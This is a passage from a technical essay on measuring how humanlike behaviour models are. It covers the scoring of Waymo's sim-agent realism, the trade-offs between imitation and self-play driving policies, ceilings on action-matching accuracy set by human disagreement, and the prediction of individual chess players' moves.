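Real models show the same reversal. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of one motion-prediction model. The first repeated its most probable future 32 times, and the second drew varied futures. Their average errors were almost equal, at 6.82 and 6.87 metres, but the varied version scored higher on a likelihood-based measure of realism, at 0.421 against 0.338.

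The problem also occurs outside traffic, in general time-series forecasting. *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) looked for alternatives to the model with the lowest squared error, allowing up to 5% more error. Choosing one of these alternatives could make forecasts more realistic, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the measure of realism. The measure with the largest gains compares the spread of values and ignores their order, so it does not penalise a shuffled series.

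### How the Waymo challenge scores a simulator

The self-driving car company Waymo launched its Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023. Engineers want to test a self-driving car among simulated road users who respond to it, which replayed recordings can't do. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the replayed driver behind it still drives as recorded, so human drivers appear far more aggressive than they are.

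Montali and colleagues define realistic road users as ones that match the distribution of real driving. Their test works as follows.

1. The simulator receives about one second of recorded movement and a map. A scene can contain up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. It continues the scene for 8 seconds, at ten steps per second, and does this 32 times. The rules require it to take account of its own earlier steps as it goes.
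3. A scoring program converts each future into features. The 2023 version had nine. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration and the two corresponding measures of turning. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs. Two describe the map: distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road.
4. For each road user and feature, the program makes a histogram of the values in the 32 futures. It pools all time steps, and it adds a count of 0.1 to each bin so that none has a probability of zero.
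5. It looks up the probability of the recorded value at each step and takes the geometric mean over the steps.
6. It combines the features in a weighted average and then averages over scenes.

Step 5 gives feature $j$ the score

$$m_j = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_j(x_{j,t})\right)$$

where $x_{j,t}$ is the recorded value at step $t$ and $p_j$ is the histogram. The score is 1 if the histogram gives every recorded value a probability of 1. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other feature.

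This is related to log-loss but not the same. It scores a handful of features separately, so a simulator can get each one right but the combination wrong. Pooling the time steps also discards their order, so a car that drives for four seconds and then waits for four has the same speed histogram as one that waits first. Montali and colleagues chose pooling so that a simulator would not have to reproduce each action at exactly the recorded moment.

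The final step causes a subtler departure because it averages likelihoods, not their logarithms. Suppose 4% of recordings contain a collision, nothing in the history shows which ones, and each scene has one scored road user. A simulator that collides in 4% of its futures gives the recorded outcome a probability of 0.96 in scenes without a collision and 0.04 in scenes with one, which averages 0.92. A simulator that never collides averages about 0.96. Log-loss would rank the first simulator higher, because it heavily penalises giving almost no probability to something that happens. The challenge can therefore reward a simulator for leaving out rare events that nobody could foresee.

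### Why replayed human driving scores less than 1

As a reference, Montali and colleagues submitted the recorded futures, copied 32 times, which scored 0.722 overall. Random movement scored 0.155, cars that kept their last speed and heading scored 0.287, and MVTE, the winner of the 2023 round, scored 0.645.

The replay scores below 1 because of the pooling. Suppose a car spends half of the recording in one speed bin and half in another. The histogram of its replay gives each bin a probability of 1/2, so every recorded value gets 1/2 and the feature score is 0.5. In general, ignoring the small added counts, a replay scores $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits of the feature's values over the recording. The replay got the maximum score for collisions and for staying on the road, which each have a single yes-or-no value per future, but only 0.330 for acceleration, which changes constantly.

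Montali and colleagues call 0.722 a practical upper bound because the replay uses the same recorded behaviour it is scored against. A perfect simulator without access to those recordings would score lower. If half the drivers at a junction stop and half keep moving, each at a steady speed, a replay scores 1 for speed and a perfect simulator scores 0.5. The gap between a model's score and the replay's therefore overstates how much the model could still improve, though nobody knows by how much, since a perfect simulator's score on the whole test is unknown.

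The leading models now have similar scores. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a score of 0.7865 for its own model and scores between 0.7857 and 0.7864 for three others. The top score in *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) is 0.7867. For comparison, *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists 0.833 for replayed human driving, a figure from a 2024 paper.

Trajectory error still ranks these models differently from realism. In *AutoWorld*'s table of nine models, the one with the smallest best-of-32 error, 1.28 metres, has the second-lowest realism. The model with the second-highest realism has the second-largest error.

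Ahmadi and colleagues trained their model directly on the realism score, rewarding each simulated future according to how much the group's score would fall without it. This raised the score on validation scenes from 0.7804 to 0.7830, with a standard error of about 0.0003. Rewarding low trajectory error instead left it at 0.7801. They warn that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the metric, rather than because simulators have become as realistic as they can be.

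### Collisions, label errors and changes to the rules

Cornelisse gives the most detailed criticism in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. In the version she examined, collisions and leaving the road each make up 25% of the total score. The metric records only whether a future contains such an event. Starting from a replay that scored 0.82, she added one collision to each of the 32 futures, and the score fell to 0.57. When she put a collision at every step of a single future, the score barely changed.

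The recordings contain errors. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3% left the road. She thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling mistakes, because the dataset shows ordinary driving. Lu and colleagues report a similar off-road rate of about 17%.

Cornelisse then switched off every collision and off-road flag in the recorded trajectories, to represent a driver who behaves like a human but never collides or leaves the road. This ideal driver scored only 0.72. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites this result, alongside 0.82 for human driving, as a reason for not using the Waymo score as its main measure. But Cornelisse had cleaned the scenes behind the 0.82 of collisions and off-road events, and had not done so for the 0.72, so the difference doesn't show exactly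 how much driving safely lowers the score.

The experiment also exaggerates what a trained model would lose, because the comparison is with a copy that has information no real simulator has about which recordings contain a false collision. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used hand-written rules to steer a simulator away from bad behaviour. The simulator's collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, and its realism fell from 0.7647 to 0.7611. This small drop in realism was not all due to the missing collisions, because the motion score fell as well. Ahmadi and colleagues saw a similar drop in realism, from 0.7804 to 0.7786, when they rewarded a model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

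Waymo has changed the metric several times. In December 2023 it corrected how the program detects collisions and road departures, as Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* records. The 2025 version added a feature for running red lights and a filter on time to collision. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the program now also smooths its estimates of speed and acceleration and treats road users as capsules instead of boxes when it checks for collisions. These changes reduce some false alarms but do not address the weighting or the loss of timing. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the features and their weights change from year to year.

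Scores from different years are therefore not comparable. MVTE scores 0.645 under the rules in Montali and colleagues' paper but 0.747 in Ahmadi and colleagues' table, which uses the 2025 weights and gives every model full marks for red lights. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *BehaviorGPT* that their model won the 2024 round with 0.7473, and the same table lists it at 0.7637. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026 but is keeping its leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges*.

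### More realistic but less safe

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a conflict between likelihood and safety. It compares an imitation model with policies that learned through self-play, in which a program practises driving among copies of itself. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

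Self-play alone can produce driving that works among the copies but does not fit in with people. To prevent this, the researchers first cloned a small amount of human driving. They then penalised the self-play policy $\pi$ for departing from this clone, the anchor $\pi_0$, by adding a term to its training loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

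This is the excess log-loss from the start of this section, but with the anchor in place of the population and measured in situations the policy itself reaches. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The imitation model was a version of SMART, which predicts road users' next movements much as a language model predicts words. It learned from the full Waymo training set and then trained further in simulation. In the main safety test, each policy drove one car through 10,000 held-out scenes while all other road users followed their recorded movements. Replayed drivers can run into the car from behind, so the researchers separately counted the collisions that the policy caused.

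| Policy | Human driving used | Realism | At-fault collisions | Leaves the road | Collisions among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Plain self-play | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Imitation is the most realistic, anchored self-play causes the fewest collisions, and plain self-play leaves the road least. With three hours of human driving, the anchored policy's at-fault rate fell slightly further, to 0.6%, but more human data did not make it more realistic.

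The gap in realism may understate imitation's lead. The self-play policies receive each car's recorded destination, which makes its later movements easier to reproduce. Ahmadi and colleagues describe SMART as predicting from the road users' movements and the map. If the version in this comparison was not given destinations, the self-play policies had information that SMART lacked.

Realism is still somewhat related to safety. Plain self-play is the least realistic of the three and causes the most collisions when driving among replayed humans. It drives fast and squeezes through narrow gaps, finishing in 38 steps on average, against 64 for the anchored policy. Its collisions are also more severe. In 23.3% of them, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for the anchored policy.

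The safety figures have limits too, because replayed drivers do not brake, swerve or make room. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against replayed drivers. These policies had at-fault rates of only 0.2–0.3% in that test but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves, so a policy can score well partly because it is used to drivers who never react. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, though they still did better than the other two. No one has tested whether this advantage would hold among real drivers.

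### What each standard is fit for

Realism and safety scores conflict partly because they give weight to different moments. Most of a drive is spent keeping to a lane at a normal speed, and 52 days of human driving gives a model many examples of that. Collisions depend on a few rare moments, which self-play generates in large numbers. The anchored policies had about 63 years of simulated driving in which to make mistakes and learn from the consequences.

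A model gets the best likelihood score by making errors as often as people do, but the best safety score by making none. Human errors are useful in a simulator. Montali and colleagues note that some real drivers are distracted, and that removing collisions from a simulation afterwards may hide those the self-driving car would have caused. A company that tests its car only among flawless drivers will overestimate its safety.

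Likelihood is the wrong main standard for the policy that drives the car, because passengers do not want it to copy the average driver's lapses. For that policy, Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and road departures as hard limits and measuring resemblance to people separately. Benchmarks that compare a planned route with what the human driver did have a similar problem. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that such scores penalise deviations from the recording even when the driving is good.

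Human-likeness is still useful in a car that shares the road with people, who need to anticipate what it will do. A policy that does poorly on both human-likeness and task success can often improve on both. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, moved a policy trained in Boston to Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side. There, it reached its destination in only 42% of runs and scored 0.679 for realism. After anchored self-play on Singapore's map, it succeeded in more than 90% of runs and its realism score rose to about 0.765. Beyond a certain point, improving one measure worsened the other. The researchers therefore kept several versions of the policy with different balances of success and realism, so that whoever deploys it can choose between them.

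## Matching human actions, and the ceiling set by human disagreement

Log-loss takes account of the probability a model gave to each human action. A simpler test counts how often the model's action is the one the person took. For $n$ held-out actions, this action-matching accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat a(s_i) = a_i\big]$$

Here $a_i$ is what the person did in situation $s_i$, $\hat a(s_i)$ is the model's action there, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The score is hard to judge on its own, because 57% is poor if people nearly always do the same thing in a given situation but may be the best possible if they often differ.

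### Three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1

Suppose people in some situation independently choose action A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. Two random people then make the same choice with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

A model that always picks A matches a random person 60% of the time. A model that draws its action from the same three probabilities as the population matches only 46% of the time, as another random person would, even though it copies the population exactly.

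Much depends on whether the evaluator draws an action from the model's probabilities or simply takes the most probable one:

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Accuracy, drawn action | Accuracy, top action | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 60% | 60% | Infinite |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 46% | 60% | 1.30 bits |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 37% | 60% | 1.45 bits |

Taking each model's top action gives all three models the same score, because the score depends only on which action ranks first. Sampling an action gives them different scores but ranks them in the wrong order. If the model's probabilities are $q_a$ and the population's are $p_a$, a sampled action matches the human action with probability $\sum_a p_a q_a$. This is a weighted average of the population's probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so shifting the model's probability towards A always raises it.

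*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports both kinds of score for a chess model that takes instructions in plain language. Its "expected accuracy" is the drawn-action score, the average probability the model gave to the move the person played. This uses more of the model's output than top-move accuracy does, but it still rewards overconfidence. A model that exactly matched how often people play each move would have an expected accuracy equal to the rate at which two people choose the same move, so a model that scores higher gives more probability to popular moves than people do.

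Matching human choices more often than humans match each other is therefore not evidence of superhuman ability. The model that always picks A exceeds the human agreement rate by 14 percentage points only because it never makes a minority choice.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured the same gap with real people. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of image classifiers disagreed, and ten people chose between two labels for each image. Two people agreed 81.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other nine predicted a person's choice 85.9% of the time. A model that scored 84% would have agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, but less often than the majority vote did. The 17 classifiers that were not used to make the images averaged 67.3%, which is too low for human disagreement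 to explain.

When Reznik and colleagues included the person's own answer in the vote, the figure rose to 88.1%. The best possible score should lie between the scores of the two votes. The vote of nine scores slightly too low because nine people may not choose the population's favourite label when opinion is closely divided. The vote of ten scores too high because it includes the answer it is predicting. The range is much wider with fewer people. If 60% of a population prefers one of two labels and only three people judge each image, the two votes average 52% and 76%, while the best possible score is 60%.

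### Predicting the next move in chess

Chess has some of the largest tests of this kind. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) calls the measure move-matching accuracy and uses a test set built by the developers of an earlier model, Allie. The set contains 884,049 positions from fast games played on Lichess in 2022. Allie's developers left out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and everything after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, because hurried moves are more erratic.

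| Model | Parameters | Sees earlier moves or positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Allie, looking ahead | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1 points, so Maia-3's lead is real. The two Maia models and Allie also receive the players' ratings. GPT-3.5, a general language model, beat Maia-2, but unlike Maia-2, it received the earlier moves.

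The choice of positions affects the score, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) tested a newer model on complete games and found that the opening was the hardest phase to predict. Otter matched 52.5% of moves in the first 30 turns (counting both players' turns), 55.8% in the next 50 and 62.5% after that. Even a model that has memorised the popular openings can't tell which one a player will choose.

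Otter also underpredicts blunders. Tarun Kumar S attributes this to the rarity of blunders in training. The test contributes too, because even a model that gives a particular blunder the right probability will seldom rank it first. Accuracy is similarly insensitive to style. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training on individual players' games raised Maia-2's mean accuracy by only 0.5%, and treats the small gain as a limitation of the measure.

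### What move history adds

In chess, the current position and a few details, such as whether a player may still castle, determine which moves are legal and how good they are. Earlier moves can still help predict a person's next move because they give clues to the player's plans and habits. Monroe and colleagues trained the smallest version of Maia-3 with different amounts of history. Accuracy was 54.0% with the current position alone, and adding the previous seven positions raised it to 55.4%. Going back 31 positions gave no further gain. History helped most in predicting the moves of weaker players.

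The ceiling on accuracy, like the floor on log-loss, depends on the model's inputs, so adding history can raise it. Suppose half of the people in the three-action situation attacked on their previous move and half defended. Attackers now choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and defenders with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The overall probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a model given only the situation can't exceed 60% accuracy. A model also given the previous move can predict A for attackers and B for defenders, which is right (90% + 50%)/2 = 70% of the time.

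Otter gained much more from history. Its accuracy rose from 47.6% with the position alone to 52.9% with the last 20 moves, and to 55.2% with the time control and clock information added. But the version without history was weak. Maia-2, which also sees only the position, scored 53.25% in its developers' own test, so some of Otter's gain may come from making up for faults that a better position-only model would not have.

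Otter's 55.2% can't be compared with Maia-3's 57.1% either. Otter's test used 1.1 million positions from slower games played in February 2025, with equal numbers from 11 rating groups, and included opening moves.

### Why the ceiling in chess is hard to measure

Monroe and colleagues suspect that Maia-3 is already near the ceiling for weak and average players, because its accuracy at predicting their moves appears to level off at around 50%. They argue that these players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, while strong players are more consistent but harder to model. To support this, they report that making the model larger helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones.

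This is reasonable evidence that larger models of the same kind will gain little on weaker players, but a model given more information might still do better. Maia-3 does not receive clock information, and adding it to Otter improved predictions in every rating group, including players below 1100. The gain might be smaller on Maia-3's test, which leaves out the most hurried moves.

For the very best players, Maia-3 is clearly below the ceiling. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a second network the predictions of the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 and Stockfish's evaluations of Maia-3's 16 most probable moves. On fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Stockfish's evaluations depend on the position, which Maia-3 already had, so most of this gain came from analysing the position better rather than from learning more about the player. Matilda uses no such evaluations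 for players below 2500, so it doesn't test Monroe and colleagues' suggestion about weaker players.

Measuring the ceiling directly requires many people's choices in the same situation. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, point out that the same or a similar chess position may not recur outside the early game. If a position occurs once and the player moves a knight, we can't tell from the record whether all players would have made that move or only 60% of them.

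A second occurrence helps, but the estimated ceiling is still too high. Suppose two people each choose among A, B and C. If they agree, which happens 46% of the time, the most common choice has a share of 100%, and otherwise its share is 50%. The average is 0.46 × 100% + 0.54 × 50% = 73%, well above the true ceiling of 60%. On average, the most common choice in a small sample looks more popular than it is.

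Pairs do give a fair estimate of how often two people agree, and this puts limits on the ceiling. If $p_{\max}$ is the favourite's true share, the agreement rate $A = \sum_a p_a^2$ is a weighted average of the shares and so can't exceed $p_{\max}$. It is also at least $p_{\max}^2$, because that is one of its terms. Therefore

$$A \le p_{\max} \le \sqrt{A}$$

The same limits hold for averages over many situations. An agreement rate of 46% means the ceiling is between 46% and 68%. For Reznik and colleagues' images, the agreement rate is 81.3%, so the ceiling is between 81.3% and 90.2%. Their two votes narrow this range to between 85.9% and 88.1%.

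A ceiling measured on chess openings may not hold for the rest of the game. A researcher could show the same middlegame position to a hundred players, but they would be solving a puzzle, without the original player's clock, opponent or plan. Existing tests do provide a lower limit. Maia-3 scored 57.1%, so the ceiling for its inputs on that test can't be much lower, but nobody knows how much higher it is.

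### Pairwise agreement is not the ceiling

Some researchers estimate a ceiling by assuming that every question has one right answer and that people sometimes miss it. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, had travel experts compare pairs of holiday plans, with three experts for each pair. Two experts agreed 71.7% of the time. Qu and colleagues assumed three possible verdicts and supposed that each expert gives the right one with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The agreement rate is then

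$$r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{2} = 0.717$$

which gives $r \approx 0.839$. A perfect judge would match a single expert 83.9% of the time, even though two experts match each other only 71.7% of the time.

Qu and colleagues use 83.9% as the human ceiling for their automatic scorer, which agreed with the experts' majority on 60.3% of pairs. But a majority is more reliable than one expert. Under the same assumptions, when at least two of the three experts agree, their verdict is right about 96% of the time. A perfect judge could therefore score well above 83.9% on this test, so the scorer is further from the ceiling than it seems. The estimate also counts all disagreement as error, but if some experts like busy holidays and others like slow ones, there may be no right verdict.

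### Estimating a ceiling from ratings

When people give ratings instead of choosing actions, researchers usually measure a model by its correlation with the average rating. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means no linear relationship. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, explain two ceilings for this case. Both start from a simple model of person $j$'s rating of item $i$:

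$$y_{ij} = \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the average rating the whole population would give item $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is person $j$'s rating minus that average. Suppose $\tau_i$ has a variance of 1 across items, the differences $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are independent with a variance of 4, and 16 people rate every item.

**Leave one person out.** The researcher correlates each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then averages over people:

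$$r_{\text{LOO}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{corr}\big(y_{ij},\, \bar y_{i,(-j)}\big)$$

$k$ is the number of people, and $\bar y_{i,(-j)}$ is the average without person $j$. In the example, the value is $1/\sqrt{5 \times (1 + 4/15)} \approx 0.40$. It measures how well a typical person agrees with the group, and a good model can easily exceed it.

**Take the square root of reliability.** The reliability of the average rating is the share of its variance that comes from $\tau_i$:

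$$R = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}$$

With 16 people, $R = 1/(1 + 4/16) = 0.8$. An ideal model would predict $\tau_i$ exactly, and its correlation with the average rating would be $\sqrt{R} \approx 0.89$, which is the ceiling.

**Split the people in half.** Another way to find $R$ is to divide the people at random into two equal groups and correlate the groups' averages. In the example, two groups of eight correlate at $r_{\text{half}} = 1/(1 + 4/8) \approx 0.67$. This is too low for the full sample, because an average of eight people is noisier than an average of 16. The Spearman–Brown correction makes up the difference:

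$$R = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{R}$$

This again gives 0.8 and 0.89, so it too is a ceiling for an ideal model. Researchers usually repeat the split many times and average the results.

A model that correlates at 0.6 with the average rating would beat the typical person's 0.40 but still be far from 0.89. Wan and colleagues found something similar using ratings from 304 people in the United States, who judged how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a feature such as a chiselled jawline. For women and non-binary people, the language models' correlations tended to be around or above the typical rater's. The models also gave the top ratings of 6 and 7 less often than people did, but this barely lowers the correlation, which doesn't depend on the overall spread of the ratings.

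The reliability of human ratings limits the share of variance that a model can explain, and the square root of reliability limits the correlation. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, compared a program's estimates of how safe streets feel with 3,669 ratings by local people. The correlation was 0.262, against a ceiling of 0.737. The program therefore reached about 36% of the highest possible correlation but explained only (0.262/0.737)² ≈ 13% of the explainable variance. Because the ceiling was so much higher than the program's correlation, disagreement among the raters wasn't the main reason for the low score.

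### When the estimates are wrong

In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) worked out how noise ceiling estimates behave when people differ in lasting ways. They studied estimates for models that predict brain activity, for example while someone watches a film. They derived formulas for four common estimators, checked them on simulated recordings, and compared the patterns with three real datasets. Given enough data, the standard methods work well when all recordings come from one person under the same conditions, but most estimates are too low when the recordings come from different people.

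In the rating example, suppose 3 of the 4 units of variance in people's departures are stable personal taste and only 1 is random error. The average of these 16 people then contains 1 + 3/16 = 1.19 units of variance that would recur if the same people rated the items again, and 1/16 = 0.06 units of error. A model that learned their tastes could reach a correlation of $\sqrt{1.19/1.25} \approx 0.97$. The split-half method still gives 0.89, because it treats taste as error. That is the right ceiling for predicting what the wider population thinks, but it is too low for predicting these 16 people. The gap between the two ceilings shrinks as the number of people grows.

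Leave-one-out has another problem that adding more people does not remove. It arises when the model makes a separate prediction for each person, as brain models usually do. Maier and colleagues show that the estimate then approaches the true ceiling multiplied by a number that measures how closely the person's pattern of responses resembles the group's. This number can be small for a person with unusual responses.

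The estimated ceiling can also be too high. If people make the same mistakes, for example because they tire at the same point in a fixed sequence of items, every estimator counts those mistakes as agreement. The split-half estimate can be too high when there are few items and agreement is weak, because the method replaces negative values under the square root with zero.

The general lesson applies to human actions, but the formulas don't directly. They concern correlations between series of numbers, not the share of moves a model matches, and Maier and colleagues tested them only on brain scans and electrical recordings from the scalp. The leave-one-out problem matters less for a model that makes one prediction for everybody, such as a chess model that isn't given the players' names. It matters again once the model is given names. If half the drivers always go left, like Ana, and half always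 go right, like Dora, a vote of the others predicts a driver's turn only about half the time, but a model with the drivers' names can be right every time. To find the ceiling for such a model, a researcher needs repeated choices from the same person.

When only a low estimate of the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range, from the raw score to the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling. For Parkinson and colleagues' program, that range would be 0.26 to 0.36.

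### A ceiling belongs to the people sampled

A ceiling measured on one group may be wrong for another. In the three-action example, the ceiling is 60% for the whole population if the model sees only the situation, but 90% in a test made up of attackers and 50% in one made up of defenders. The same model's score could therefore differ by many points depending on who is in the test. Otter's accuracy ranges from 49.5% for players rated below 1100 to 57.4% for those rated 1900–1999, so a test with more strong players would have given it a higher overall score.

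The ratings studies have the same limit. Wan and colleagues' raters all lived in the United States, and Parkinson and colleagues' ratings came from two places in northern England. People elsewhere might agree with each other more or less than these raters did, or agree on different answers.

It also helps to check that the sample consists of people. Carlson found that 76–98% of the raw data for players rated above 3000 came from computer programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, and removed those games before testing. A ceiling estimated from the unfiltered games would mostly have reflected how predictable chess programs are.

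## Comparing the model with a chosen group or one person

When demonstrators differ, an evaluator can still get a clear reference by asking the model for one person's behaviour. Some models accept a label, such as a driver's name, along with the situation. Researchers call this conditioning. If the evaluator asks such a model to drive like Dora, it should pass the post on the right, as she does, and the evaluator can compare its driving with runs by Dora that were left out of the training data.

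Given a label $z$, the model outputs $q(a \mid s, z)$, and the reference is $\pi_z(a \mid s)$, the policy of the person or group that the label names. A label can also be a chess rating, a country or a description such as "a woman of 34 with a university degree".

### Controls for a conditioned model

A good score on Dora's runs doesn't show that the model has learned anything about Dora, because the model may predict everyone well. In the earlier case, Ana and Dora each keep to their own side in 90% of runs. Suppose the model has learned both habits exactly.

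| Prediction | Log-loss on Dora's runs | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model given Dora's name | 0.47 bits | – |
| Model given no name | 1 bit | Does a name help? |
| Model given Ana's name | 3.0 bits | Does it have to be the right name? |
| Table of Dora's earlier choices | 0.47 bits | Does the model add anything to counting? |

The wrong name is a necessary control because conditioning often involves extra training. If an engineer makes a "Dora model" by training further on Dora's runs, the model may just get better at steering in general. It would then beat the original model on Ana's runs as well as Dora's.

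The table of past choices is the easiest control to forget. Here the model does no better than a count of Dora's left and right turns. The model can only beat the table by predicting something the table doesn't cover, such as what Dora does at a wider post.

### Chess players by rating

Chess researchers first modeled groups of players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) trained nine networks, together called Maia, each on 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900. As a wrong-label control, the researchers tested every network on every band. Each network was most accurate at or near its own band, and its accuracy fell on both sides. Accuracy ranged from 46%, when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of players rated 1100, to just over 52%.

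The same test exposed a problem with the usual way of making weak computer opponents, which is to cut short the program's search. Versions of Stockfish with a shortened search matched 33–41% of human moves, and all of them matched strong players more often than weak ones. Cutting the search makes the program lose more games but doesn't make it play like a weak person, which an evaluator who compared only win rates would miss.

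*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that receives the rating as an input. For each of 11 rating bands it stores an embedding, a list of numbers that is adjusted in training and changes how the rest of the network behaves. Tang and colleagues compared the two designs on 110 players whom neither had modelled individually. Accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.5%. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log-loss in bits, fell from 5.45 to 4.53, a drop in log-loss from about 2.45 bits to 2.18. The single network therefore assigned better probabilities, even though its top choice was right about as often.

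### From rating bands to single players

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) moved from modeling groups to modeling individuals by training a separate copy of a Maia network on each player's games. This worked well for players with an enormous number of games and badly for everyone else. Tang and colleagues' method, Maia4All, needs far less data.

| Method | Games per player | Accuracy from rating alone | Accuracy with the player's games |
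|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per player | 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| Separate network per player | 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| Separate network per player | 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| Maia4All | 20 | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| Maia4All | 500 | 51.5% | 53.7% |

When trained on 1,000 games, the personal network did worse than the one for the player's rating band, probably because it had overfitted. Maia4All gets about the same gain from 20 games as the older method got from 5,000, though the two tests used different players. Fewer than 1% of players on Lichess have played 5,000 games.

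Maia4All works in three steps.

1. Tang and colleagues pick players with long histories from every rating band. They give each of these "prototypes" an embedding of their own and train Maia-2 further on their games.
2. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves look most similar. A weighted average of their embeddings serves as a first guess.
3. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only that player's embedding and leaves the rest of the network alone.

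Twenty games contain about 800 usable positions, which is too few to retrain a network but enough to adjust one short list of numbers. The prototypes also matter. When Tang and colleagues left out the prototypes and fitted an embedding directly to Maia-2, accuracy after 20 games rose only to 51.9%.

The gain from knowing the player depends on which model is used as the control. Given only a rating, the network scores 50.1% after the first step, compared with 51.5% for the original Maia-2. Using this weaker network as the control would make knowing the player seem to add 3.1 points instead of 1.8.

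The 2020 paper tests more directly whether a network fits its own player better than other players' networks do. The researchers ran each player's network on 100 games by every other player. In 94.5% of cases, the network with the most correct predictions was the one trained on the player whose games were being predicted. This result excludes the first ten moves of each game, counting both sides. With only ten games, the player's own network was the most accurate 86% of the time if every move counted, 47% without the first ten moves and 11% without the first 30. Much of what identifies a player is therefore a habit of playing certain openings. Openings don't explain everything, because the personal networks also predicted moves better than the rating-band networks throughout the game, long after almost every position was new.

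Given about 20 games by one player, Tang and colleagues could identify that player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. But they used the matching network from the second step, so the result doesn't show that the predicted moves themselves are specific to the player.

To isolate the effect of a player's identity, Carlson gave each player a list of 32 numbers, kept one generic list for unknown players, and compared the results of using each list with the same model and decisions. Among players rated above 2500, the personal list lowered log-loss by only 0.41%. Among club players, the reduction grew as ratings fell, from 0.28% just below 2500 to 1.39% near 1000, perhaps because weaker players consider a wider range of moves. Personalisation began to help after about 60 decisions, or roughly two games.

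A personal label might only give the model a measure of the player's strength. Carlson checked this by predicting players' ratings from their lists, and the lists explained only 12–16% of the variation. The lists therefore mostly record something other than strength. The gains are small, but they are improvements over a model that already receives the ratings and recent positions.

### Why move accuracy is too blunt for style

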